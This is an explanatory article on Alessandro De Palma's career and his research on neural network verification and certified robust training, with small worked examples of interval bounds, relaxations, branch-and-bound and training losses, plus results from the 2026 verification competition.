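# Alessandro De Palma: career and research on neural network verification and certified training

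## His career and the problem he works on

Alessandro De Palma is a computer scientist who works on neural network verification, which means proving by computation that a property of a network holds for every input within some range. The property he has studied most is robustness. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an imperceptible change to the pixels, and a verifier tries to prove that no change below a given size has this effect. He also works on certified training, which produces networks that are easier to verify. He is Assistant Professor in Data Science at the London School of Economics (LSE). His LSE staff profile, *Dr Alessandro De Palma*, gives his field as the intersection of applied optimisation and deep learning, with a focus on trustworthy AI.

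Before he turned to verification, De Palma worked on making large computations more efficient and on optimisation, which is the search for the highest or lowest value a function can take.

### Early work on faster algorithms

In 2017 De Palma was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he helped build a system to predict spells of dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. *Distributed Stratified Locality Sensitive Hashing for Critical Event Prediction in the Cloud* (De Palma, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2017) describes the system, which compares a patient's recent readings with stored ones and predicts from the ten closest matches. Searching every stored reading is slow, so the system uses hash functions that tend to put similar readings in the same bucket, and searches only the matching buckets. On 1.37 million stretches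 of data, it needed about 21 times fewer comparisons than an exhaustive search, with a 10% loss on the measure of prediction quality. Speedups of up to a hundred times were possible with a larger loss.

His next paper, written with Torsten Hoefler and others, was *Communication-Avoiding Parallel Minimum Cuts and Connected Components* (Gianinazzi, Kalvoda and colleagues, 2018). It looks for the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a graph, a set of points joined by edges, in two. On a large parallel machine, moving data between processors takes much of the time. The team's algorithms reduce that time by deleting some of the edges at random, solving the smaller graph, and using its solution to solve the original. They tested the method on a petascale supercomputer and presented it in Vienna in February 2018.

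By September 2018 De Palma was at IBM Research in Zurich, in a group with Haralampos Pozidis. *Benchmarking and Optimization of Gradient Boosting Decision Tree Algorithms* (Anghel, Papandreou and colleagues, 2018) compared three software packages that build a predictor from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Graphics processors sped up training by an average of 7.26 times for XGBoost, 3.7 times for Catboost and 2.35 times for LightGBM. The fastest package did not always perform best. On one dataset of over ten million examples, LightGBM started slowly but ended with better settings than XGBoost, and on another dataset XGBoost ran out of memory.

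In March 2019, De Palma, by then affiliated with the University of Oxford, again worked with the Zurich group on a paper that also dealt with finding good settings for a model. *Sampling Acquisition Functions for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (De Palma, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2019) covers functions that are slow to evaluate, such as the error of a model that takes hours to train. Bayesian optimisation picks each new point to try with an acquisition function, which scores how promising and informative the point is. Running several machines at once is of little use if they all try the same point, so the method draws a slightly different acquisition function at random for each machine. In the experiments, it consistently found better minima than parallel Thompson sampling, an earlier randomised method, but the team left theoretical bounds on its performance to future work.

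### The Oxford doctorate

De Palma did his doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford's centre for doctoral training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS). On the centre's alumni page, he writes that the first year, before he settled into his own research, gave him "a better perspective on machine learning research at large". Oxford's record of his thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training*, is dated 2023 and lists his supervisors as Philip Torr, of the Department of Engineering Science, and P. Mudigonda, who publishes mostly as M. Pawan Kumar. Kumar led Oxford's Optimisation for Vision and Learning group. The OVAL framework, verification software that De Palma helped build, is named after the group's initials.

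Most of the thesis concerns algorithms that verify networks and a way of training networks to suit those algorithms that takes little computation. The last part is about training one network on several tasks at once. Researchers had proposed specialised schemes to stop the tasks from interfering with each other. With Vitaly Kurin, a fellow AIMS student, and others, De Palma found that these schemes did about as well as simply minimising the sum of all the tasks' losses. He calls the results surprising in the thesis and explains them only in part. The paper came out in 2022 as *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, and it is the only one of the six publications in ML Anthology's *De Palma, Alessandro* that is unrelated to verification or robustness.

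IBM awarded De Palma a PhD fellowship in 2020, in a round that drew hundreds of applications from 140 universities, according to AIMS CDT's *AIMS student awarded IBM PhD Fellowship*. He also interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during his doctorate, according to the biography accompanying *Neural network verification*, the abstract for his later talk at Oxford.

De Palma is also linked to DeepMind through his co-authors Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Pushmeet Kohli and Robert Stanforth, who have all worked there. Bunel, Dvijotham and Kohli wrote a 2020 paper with De Palma, Kumar and Torr about computing bounds for verification, and Stanforth later co-authored work on training. Bunel is the most frequent collaborator of the four, having co-authored four of the six De Palma papers that ML Anthology lists.

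### Imperial, Paris and LSE

After Oxford, De Palma became a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London, where he worked on what he described for the AIMS CDT as "closely-related topics". His main collaborator there was Alessio Lomuscio, who is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence and researches the verification of neural networks and autonomous agents, according to Imperial's *Towards Verifiable AI*. Their first joint preprint listed on rankdblp, an index of computer science publications, dates from 2023. A version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Kumar, Bunel, Dvijotham and Stanforth were co-authors, so the move to Imperial mostly expanded an existing collaboration.

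De Palma then took a second postdoctoral post at Inria Paris, part of France's national institute for computer science. His co-author there, Caterina Urban, comes from program analysis, the study of methods that prove facts about software without running it. Urban is affiliated with Inria and the École normale supérieure in Paris, according to *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues). In 2024, he and Urban released their first preprint together, with Serge Durand, Zakaria Chihani and François Terrier, on what certified training can do against ordinary attacks. He, Urban and Greta Dolcetti then turned to explanations of a network's decisions in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025).

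He has since left Inria for the Department of Statistics at LSE. His profile on the Scala Workshop site, created on 10 April 2026, already lists LSE as his affiliation.

### Why he wants proofs

De Palma has explained his reasons for this work briefly, mostly in abstracts. His thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training*, begins with the fact that neural networks, despite their publicity, were not yet widely used in safety-critical applications. He cites "fundamental concerns" about their robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability, and says the thesis aims to increase trust in such systems. In a later talk abstract, he writes that "the infamous brittleness of neural networks" creates the need for formal guarantees on their behaviour, above all against adversarial attacks.

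Other researchers in formal verification make much the same case. In the slides for *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) argues that high-stakes applications need provable guarantees, and that machine learning researchers mostly pursue performance. She shows a red traffic light that a network classified as green after one pixel was changed.

De Palma also concedes in the talk abstract that specialised network design is "crucial to meaningfully scale verification to even moderate network ...". To get the guarantees he has in mind, a network therefore has to be designed and trained for verification from the start, rather than only checked once it is finished. This is why he has developed his work on training alongside his work on verifiers.

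### What a verifier has to prove

The property at issue is local robustness, which means that no allowed change to a given input alters the class the network predicts. Robustness fails when some input x′ satisfies ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε but f(x′) ≠ f(x), in the notation of *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026). Here f(x) is the predicted class, ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, and ε is the limit on that change, called the perturbation radius. For colour images, a typical ε is 2/255 of a pixel's range, and every pixel can change by up to that amount at once.

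A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score, and as long as it is positive, the network cannot predict that other class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network is robust at an input if all nine stay positive for every allowed change to that input. This robustness is called "local" because a proof for one photograph does not apply to the next.

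A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. It has one input, x, and two neurons that apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The correct class gets the score ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5 and the only other class gets ReLU(x), so the margin is

z = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

Let the original input be 0 and the radius 1, so x can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The radius is far larger than any used for images, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

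One can find the true minimum by hand. When x is below 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin is x + 1.5, which rises from 0.5 at x = −1 to 1.5 at x = 0. When x is above 0, both neurons grow at the same rate and their growth cancels, so the margin stays at 1.5. The lowest margin is therefore 0.5, which is positive, so the network is robust at this input. De Palma describes verification as solving "a global optimisation problem over a trained neural network", which means finding the lowest margin anywhere in the allowed range, or at least showing that it is above zero.

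#### Attacks

The check that needs the least computation is an adversarial attack, which searches for an allowed change that makes the network err. Many attacks start at some point and follow the slope of the margin downward. If an attack finds an input with a negative margin, no further checking is needed, because anyone can run the network on that input and see the mistake.

If the attack finds nothing, the network may still not be robust. If the constant in the example is −0.1 instead of 0.5, the margin at x = −1 is −0.1, so the network is no longer robust. But an attack that starts at x = 0.5 misses this failure. The margin there is 0.9 and the slope is exactly zero, because the slopes of the two neurons cancel on that whole side, so the attack has no direction to follow and stops where it started. Practical attacks restart from several random points, which makes such a miss less likely,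 but no number of restarts can prove that the network is robust.

#### Interval bounds

A proof has to cover all the allowed inputs at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by computing a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. To be safe, IBP takes the lowest value of the neuron that helps the correct class and the highest value of the neuron that hurts it. With the original constant of 0.5, this gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

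The true margin never falls to −0.5, and IBP has proved nothing. It reached −0.5 by combining two values that cannot occur together. The first neuron outputs 0 only when x is −1, and the second outputs 1 only when x is 1. IBP does not account for the fact that both neurons have the same input.

How much this matters depends on the radius. For any ε up to 1, the true minimum in this example is 1.5 − ε, whereas IBP gives 1.5 − 2ε. Below a radius of 0.75, the IBP bound is positive and proves robustness. From 0.75 to 1, it fails to do so, although the network is still robust. In deep networks the slack accumulates from layer to layer, so IBP often fails at radii that matter in practice if the network was trained without taking IBP into account.

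#### Relaxations

A better bound has to take some account of how the neurons depend on x. A relaxation does this by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape. Since the larger set contains every real output, the minimum over it is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive minimum over the larger set is a valid proof.

In the example only the second neuron needs relaxing, because x + 1 is never negative on this range and the first neuron simply outputs x + 1. ReLU(x) has a bend at 0. The straight line from its value at x = −1 to its value at x = 1 is (x + 1)/2, and the function never rises above that line. Put the line in place of ReLU(x) and the margin is at least

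(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5,

which is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The bound is exact and the proof is complete. The same construction works for any ReLU neuron whose incoming value runs from a negative number l to a positive number u: the line is u(x − l)/(u − l), with x now standing for that incoming value.

The answer is exact here only by luck. In a larger network, each such line makes the relaxation a little looser, so the minimum over the relaxed set can be negative when the true minimum is positive. Finding that minimum also becomes a sizeable optimisation problem with variables for all the neurons, whereas IBP takes little more work than running the network.

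#### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, the verifier can split the range at x = 0 and bound each half using only IBP. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The margin is therefore positive over the whole range, which IBP could not prove without the split.

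The second neuron switches on at 0, so cutting there separates the cases "neuron off" and "neuron on". Verifiers for ReLU networks often split this way, one neuron at a time. If the bound for a case is still negative, they split it again on another neuron, and if they find an input with a negative margin, they stop and report it. Once a case fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear within that case and a standard linear program gives the exact minimum. Even then, IBP's bound can be too low. On the right-hand half it is 0.5, while the true minimum is 1.5. A verifier that can keep splitting until it gets exact answers is complete, meaning that with enough time it will either prove the property or find a counterexample.

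Verification can take a very long time because each neuron whose state is uncertain may double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons could produce more than a billion. Cleverer splitting helps a great deal on many networks, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but no known method can find one or rule one out for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. In practice, a tighter relaxation settles more cases without further splitting but takes longer on each. Much of De Palma's doctoral work went into computing tighter bounds fast enough to make them worthwhile.

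## Computing bounds and proving robustness

A branch-and-bound verifier spends most of its time computing bounds. Before De Palma's doctoral work, researchers usually computed tight bounds by solving a linear relaxation of the network with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs. This was slow even on small networks because a single proof can involve thousands of cases, each with its own linear program. De Palma and his Oxford co-authors wrote faster solvers for the same relaxation, then solvers for a tighter one, and changed how the verifier chooses its splits.

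### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, started from the fact that each layer of a network interacts directly only with its neighbours. They cut the network into blocks, each consisting of one layer of ReLUs and the linear step after it. Neighbouring blocks share the values that pass between them, so the method gives each block its own copy: aₖ for the earlier block and bₖ for the later one. It then drops the requirement that the copies be equal and puts a price on any difference. The price is a multiplier, ρₖ, and the resulting bound is

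q(ρ) = min [ margin + Σₖ ρₖ · (bₖ − aₖ) ],

where the minimum covers all values that satisfy each block's own constraints.

Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the blocks are independent, so the solver can minimise each block separately, and even each neuron within a block. The relaxation of an uncertain ReLU is a triangle, and the minimum always lies at one of its three corners, so the solver evaluates all three and keeps the lowest value. It then changes each multiplier in proportion to the remaining difference bₖ − aₖ and repeats.

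The small network from before has margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1. The first block computes x + 1 and x, and the second applies the ReLUs and computes the margin. With both Lagrange multipliers at 0, the second block has its minimum where the incoming values are 0 and 1, and the bound is −0.5, the same as from IBP. Every x is equally good in the first block, so we can choose x = 0, which gives the values 1 and 0. Subtracting these from the second block's values gives differences of −1 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, the multipliers become −0.5 and 0.5. The second block's minimum is now 0 and the first block adds 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

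A step size of 2 would have overshot and given −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness but is still a valid lower bound. Any values of the Lagrange multipliers give a valid bound. For a real input the two copies are equal, so the multiplier terms vanish and the expression equals the real margin. Because the relaxation includes every real input, its minimum is never higher than the lowest real margin. A verifier can therefore stop after any number of steps and use the bound it has. In the team's tests, stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse and saved little time.

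The method also suits graphics processors (GPUs). Its main operations are the ones used to run a network forward and send gradients back through it, and fast GPU software already exists for these. The neurons in a layer can be processed in parallel, as can the cases in branch-and-bound, so one GPU can work on several hundred linear programs at once.

The team wrote two solvers. One updates the multipliers as described above. The other, called the proximal solver, adds a penalty on the squared differences, which lets it calculate the best step size for its inner steps. The team also proved that, for the same multipliers, their bound is at least as tight as that of an earlier method by Dvijotham and others, which applied multipliers to the network's constraints without splitting the network into blocks.

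They tested the solvers on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The "base" network has 3,172 ReLUs, the "wide" one 6,244 and the "deep" one 6,756. Each task was to prove one image robust against one wrong class within an hour. On the deep network, the average time fell from 3,007 seconds with Gurobi to 385 with the proximal solver, and the share of timeouts fell from 54% to 6.8%. Dvijotham's method averaged 509 seconds and timed out on 9.6% of tasks. Most of the gain over Gurobi therefore came from running this type of solver on a GPU, and the decomposition added a smaller improvement. Gurobi was also at a disadvantage because it ran on a single CPU.

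### A tighter relaxation

No solver, however fast, can give a better bound than the relaxation allows. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU depends only on the neuron's total input, not on the individual inputs that produced it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The total lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle's upper edge is (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this edge allows an output of 1, but the neuron outputs 0. Two further constraints fix this by requiring the output to be at most x₁ + 1 and at most x₂ + 1. At the same point, the second constraint forces the output to 0.

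Anderson and others had worked out the full set of such constraints. There is one for nearly every subset of the neuron's inputs, so a neuron with 100 inputs has more than 10³⁰, too many for any solver to list. But the constraint that a given solution violates most is easy to find, because whether to include each input can be decided separately.

In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) built two solvers on this. Active Set begins with the triangle's constraints and a multiplier for each. After a few hundred steps, it adds multipliers for the most violated of the extra constraints and continues. In the tests of bounds alone, it added two at a time, every 450 steps, up to seven. Its bounds were better on average than those from Gurobi with one extra constraint per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time to compute.

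Active Set needs more memory with every constraint it adds. The second solver, Saddle Point, which the team added in the longer 2024 journal version, avoids this with a Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards one corner of the allowed region at each step. Almost all the multipliers are zero at a corner, so each step takes little computation, and the solver stores only certain sums of the multipliers. Its memory use grows linearly with the size of the network, even though it can use all the constraints. But it has to cap the multipliers, using caps set by a rule of thumb. If the caps are too low, the bound is still valid but looser than it could be.

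Tighter bounds made branch-and-bound faster. On the base network, replacing the proximal solver with Active Set cut the average number of cases from 82,699 to 10,449 and the average time from 884 to 415 seconds. Tightening the bounds further with more steps did not always save time. Going from 100 steps to 600 cut the time on the deep network from 200 to 148 seconds but raised it on the wide one from 163 to 181, and 1,650 steps were slower than 600 on all three networks. Saddle Point was competitive on the base network but clearly slower on the other two, so it is mainly useful when memory is short.

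### Choosing where to split

Better splitting reduces the number of cases without changing the relaxation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) combined the proximal solver with a new splitting rule in a system called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound).

The ideal rule would try every uncertain ReLU, bound the two resulting cases, and keep the best split, but this takes far too long with thousands of ReLUs. BaBSR, the earlier verifier by Bunel and others that the team had been using, instead gave each ReLU a rough score based on whichever of its two cases improved more. So it could choose a split that settled one case and left the other as hard as before.

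BaDNB's rule, Filtered Smart Branching, first gives every ReLU a rough score based on the case whose bound improves less. It uses this score and a second rough one to pick at most two candidates per layer. It then uses a fast method to compute actual bounds for both cases of each candidate, and splits on the candidate whose worse case has the highest bound. On the deep network, it computes these bounds for at most ten of the 6,756 ReLUs. The average number of cases there fell from 15,443 to 1,702, and the time from 234 seconds to 32. A rival rule that used a trained neural network to choose splits took 88 seconds, not counting the time spent training the network.

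Every relaxation needs lower and upper bounds on each hidden neuron's incoming value. BaBSR recomputed these after each split, whereas BaDNB saves work by computing them only once, at the start. This makes the bounds looser, and on the wide network the number of cases nearly tripled, from 15,750 to 43,953. But each case took much less time, so the total still fell slightly, from 248 to 230 seconds. BaDNB also gives the solver more steps per case once further splitting starts to bring smaller gains.

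The table compares average times and timeouts on 100 tasks per network. The Active Set row comes from the convex barrier paper and the others from the BaDNB paper. A timeout counts as one hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi, six CPU cores | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| BaBSR with Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
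| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| ERAN, a rival toolbox | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

BaDNB matched Active Set on the wide network and beat it on the other two, even though it used the looser relaxation. Its splitting rule and less compute-intensive handling of hidden neurons made up for the weaker bounds.

The paper's abstract gives speedups of "factors up to 50", which fits the comparison with ERAN on the deep network. On the base network, BaDNB was only 2.6 times as fast as ERAN and left more tasks unsolved. The hardware also differed, because the ERAN results came from a 2020 competition where it ran on a 14-core CPU.

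The team also tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. It timed out on 4.9% and 14.3% of the images. The best outside tool was VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio, with whom De Palma later worked at Imperial. VeriNet timed out on 23.2% and 33.9%, but it had a limit of five minutes per image while BaDNB had an hour.

### The move to α-β-CROWN

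Verifiers have since settled on a different family of bounds. CROWN, which BaDNB already used for the hidden neurons, replaces each ReLU's triangle with two straight lines, one above the function and one below. It propagates them backward through the network in a single pass, which is very fast but gives loose bounds. When De Palma and colleagues used only CROWN and a similar method to bound the cases in BaBSR, 84% of the tasks on the wide network timed out.

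A group led by Huan Zhang, now at the University of Illinois, kept the single pass and made the lines adjustable. α-CROWN optimizes the slope of each lower line by gradient ascent. It can tighten the limits on the hidden neurons in the same way, whereas BaDNB leaves them fixed. β-CROWN adds multipliers for the splits, so that a bound reflects which neurons a case has fixed as on or off. The verifier that combines them, α-β-CROWN, runs on GPUs and handles many kinds of layers besides ReLUs.

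De Palma adopted these bounds himself. The OVAL framework separates the bounding method from the splitting rule, so he could replace his own solvers and keep the rest. In 2022 he and his co-authors introduced a splitting rule called UPB in the same paper as the training method IBP-R. UPB scores neurons using information that β-CROWN has already produced while bounding the case, whereas Filtered Smart Branching computes new bounds for every candidate. UPB therefore takes less time, and its splits are of comparable quality. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* used the OVAL framework with α-β-CROWN bounds and UPB in its experiments.

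De Palma claims in his thesis that his algorithms influenced later verifiers, and there is some direct evidence for this. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues kept the decomposition into blocks but objected that it treats each neuron independently. They replaced the separate limits on the neurons with zonotopes, shapes that represent how neurons vary together, and reported tighter bounds in less time. The α-β-CROWN software also offers Filtered Smart Branching as one of its splitting rules. This rule seems to have lasted better than the solvers, whose influence on bounding is harder to find. In the tool descriptions that entrants wrote for the 2026 verification competition, nobody names Lagrangian decomposition, Active Set or BaDNB, while several teams besides Zhang's say they use CROWN-type bounds.

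### Where verifiers stand in 2026

Zhang's team won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) four years running up to 2024, according to Wyllie's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (2024). The team won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part that year, but the OVAL framework did not. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

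The tool vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. The French tool PyRAT came third. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple baseline that runs an adversarial attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools.

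The benchmark networks are now far larger than those in De Palma's early papers. They include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per task. Another network has 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, remain much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had to make them shallow and narrow. They classify only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their tasks use a radius of only 1/255.

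## Training networks so that they can be verified

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. For robustness, the ideal loss would be the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change to a training image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so practical methods use a substitute.

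Adversarial training uses the loss at an input that an attack finds. The attack may miss a worse input, so this adversarial loss can be lower than the worst-case loss but never higher. The resulting networks withstand attacks well, but verifiers usually run out of time on them. IBP training instead computes the loss from IBP's lower bounds on the margins, and this IBP loss is never lower than the worst-case loss. Networks trained this way are easy to verify but make more mistakes on ordinary images.

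Researchers describe this trade-off with three measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed change causes a mistake.

### IBP-R

De Palma's first training method, IBP-R, kept adversarial training and made the resulting networks easier to verify (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*). During training, the maximum change the attack can make to each pixel is at least 1.6 times the radius later used for verification, so the network becomes robust with some margin.

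IBP-R also penalises loose relaxations. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative l to a positive u, its triangle relaxation has an area of ½ · (−l) · u. The method computes l and u with IBP and adds the sum of these areas to the loss. A smaller triangle gives tighter bounds, and once l or u reaches zero, the verifier no longer has to split on that neuron. The method omits the penalty for images on which the attack succeeds, since they have no robustness to prove.

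On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, networks trained with IBP-R averaged 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy. Training took less than a third as long as with COLT, an earlier method that trains the network in stages. IBP-R did much worse at larger radii. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 27.55%, against 34.97% for pure IBP training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

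### Expressive losses

Other groups were also combining attacks with bounds. SABR, a method by Müller and others, ran IBP only on a small box around the attacked input and tuned the size of the box. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that the details of such methods matter less than the ability to move smoothly between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. They called a family of losses expressive if it has a parameter α, between 0 and 1, such that:

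- the loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1;
- it always lies between those two losses;
- it increases continuously with α.

SABR meets this definition, with the relative size of the box as α. To test whether expressiveness was enough, the team built three simpler losses. In the formulas below, z_adv is the margin at the attacked input, z_IBP is IBP's lower limit on the margin, and ℓ turns a margin into a loss:

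CC-IBP = ℓ((1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_IBP)

MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · ℓ(z_adv) + α · ℓ(z_IBP)

Exp-IBP = ℓ(z_adv)^(1 − α) · ℓ(z_IBP)^α

CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses.

In the small network used earlier, an attack that finds the worst input gives a margin of 0.5, while IBP gives −0.5. With the common loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the adversarial loss is 0.474 and the IBP loss is 0.974. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the margins to 0, for a loss of 0.693. MTL-IBP gives 0.724, and Exp-IBP gives √(0.474 × 0.974) = 0.680. The team proved that the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss if ℓ is convex, as it is here.

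The attack found the true minimum in this example, so the worst-case loss is 0.474 and all three losses overestimate it. In the experiments with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the best α was not always the one that brought the loss closest to the worst-case loss. The best α also depends on the verifier, because a less precise verifier needs a network with tighter bounds and therefore a larger α. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, the team used an α of 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

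Most tests in this field use CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. It is shallow because IBP's bounds get looser with every layer. With CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% standard and 63.78% certified accuracy. The best published figures for pure IBP training are 68.06% and 56.18%.

The gains over SABR were much smaller, at 0.20 and 0.50 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Exp-IBP beat the team's retuned SABR by only 0.03 and 0.33 points. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, it led by 2.40 and 0.91 points. The narrow gaps on the first two datasets fit the team's argument, since SABR is also expressive and careful tuning of α brought it close to the new losses.

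These accuracies are probably somewhat too high for all the methods. De Palma notes that he, like others in the field, tuned the settings on the images used for evaluation.

#### The link to multi-task learning

The "MTL" in MTL-IBP stands for multi-task learning. Resistance to attacks and ease of verification can be treated as two tasks, with the loss a weighted sum of their losses. De Palma had worked with such sums in his doctoral research on multi-task learning. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that a plain sum matched specialised multi-task methods when combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. They suggested that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisers.

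MTL-IBP applies a similar idea to robustness. Fan and Li had earlier used a specialised optimiser to minimise the sum of the adversarial and IBP losses, whereas MTL-IBP needs only a fixed weight. De Palma and colleagues call their loss a "scalarization", the term used in the 2022 study, but cite a 1997 work by Caruana for the multi-task view. The shared term and approach suggest a connection but do not show that the 2022 study led to MTL-IBP.

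### Using certified training against attacks

At Inria, De Palma studied whether certified training could also improve empirical accuracy, which researchers generally expected it to reduce. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every image at every pass through the data. A strong attack such as PGD takes several steps, each of which requires running the network forward and backward. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is much faster, but a network trained with FGSM can suddenly lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting FGSM. Researchers have linked this failure to a loss that is far from linear around each image, which makes a single step unreliable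 for finding the worst input.

The team noticed that networks trained with more attack steps also had lower IBP losses, and tried lowering the IBP loss directly. They trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. At ε = 8/255, the network's robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed about halfway through training, and at 24/255 it had disappeared by the third pass through the data. Adding either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

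MTL-IBP is difficult to tune on deep networks, because the IBP loss can be enormous at the start of training. On PreActResNet18, the IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times as large as on the shallower networks. If the adversarial loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, the combined loss is about a billion with MTL-IBP and 10 with Exp-IBP.

#### ForwAbs

Computing IBP bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, which is a large addition to a single-step attack. The team therefore designed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes only one run. It estimates how wide IBP's interval for the output can become:

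δ¹ = 2ε · |W¹| · **1**, then δᵏ = |Wᵏ| · δᵏ⁻¹ for each later layer.

Here |Wᵏ| holds the absolute values of the weights in layer k, and **1** is a vector of ones. The training loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the small network, ε is 1 and both neurons have an input weight of 1, so each gets a width of 2. The margin adds one neuron and subtracts the other, so ForwAbs gives it a width of 2 + 2 = 4. IBP's interval for the margin runs from −0.5 to 2.5, a width of 3. ForwAbs overestimates this width because it ignores the ReLUs, one of which cuts off the negative half of its input range. But it still pushes the weights in a direction that tightens the bounds. In the tests, it reduced the IBP loss to roughly the level of MTL-IBP and prevented the collapse under FGSM.

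#### Results at large radii and on harder datasets

The benefits were clearest at large radii on CIFAR-10. With CNN-7 trained on a longer schedule at a radius of 24/255, N-FGSM (FGSM with added noise) gave an average empirical accuracy of 0.23%. Adding ForwAbs raised it to 14.39%, above five-step PGD (11.47%) but below ten-step PGD (15.14%). Pure IBP training, which uses no attacks, had the highest accuracy at 16.73%. At 8/255, however, pure IBP reached only 29.43%, compared with 40.14% for ten-step PGD. Tuning for empirical accuracy also lowered standard accuracy considerably in many of the tests.

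The methods did less well on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, they prevented the collapse of PreActResNet18 at 20/255 and above, but reduced average robustness at smaller radii. The team had tuned them for 24/255, which may explain part of this loss. With CNN-7 at 24/255, ForwAbs reached 4.31%, compared with 6.15% for ten-step PGD. ELLE, a regulariser designed to keep the loss close to linear, also did significantly better on CIFAR-100 at every radius.

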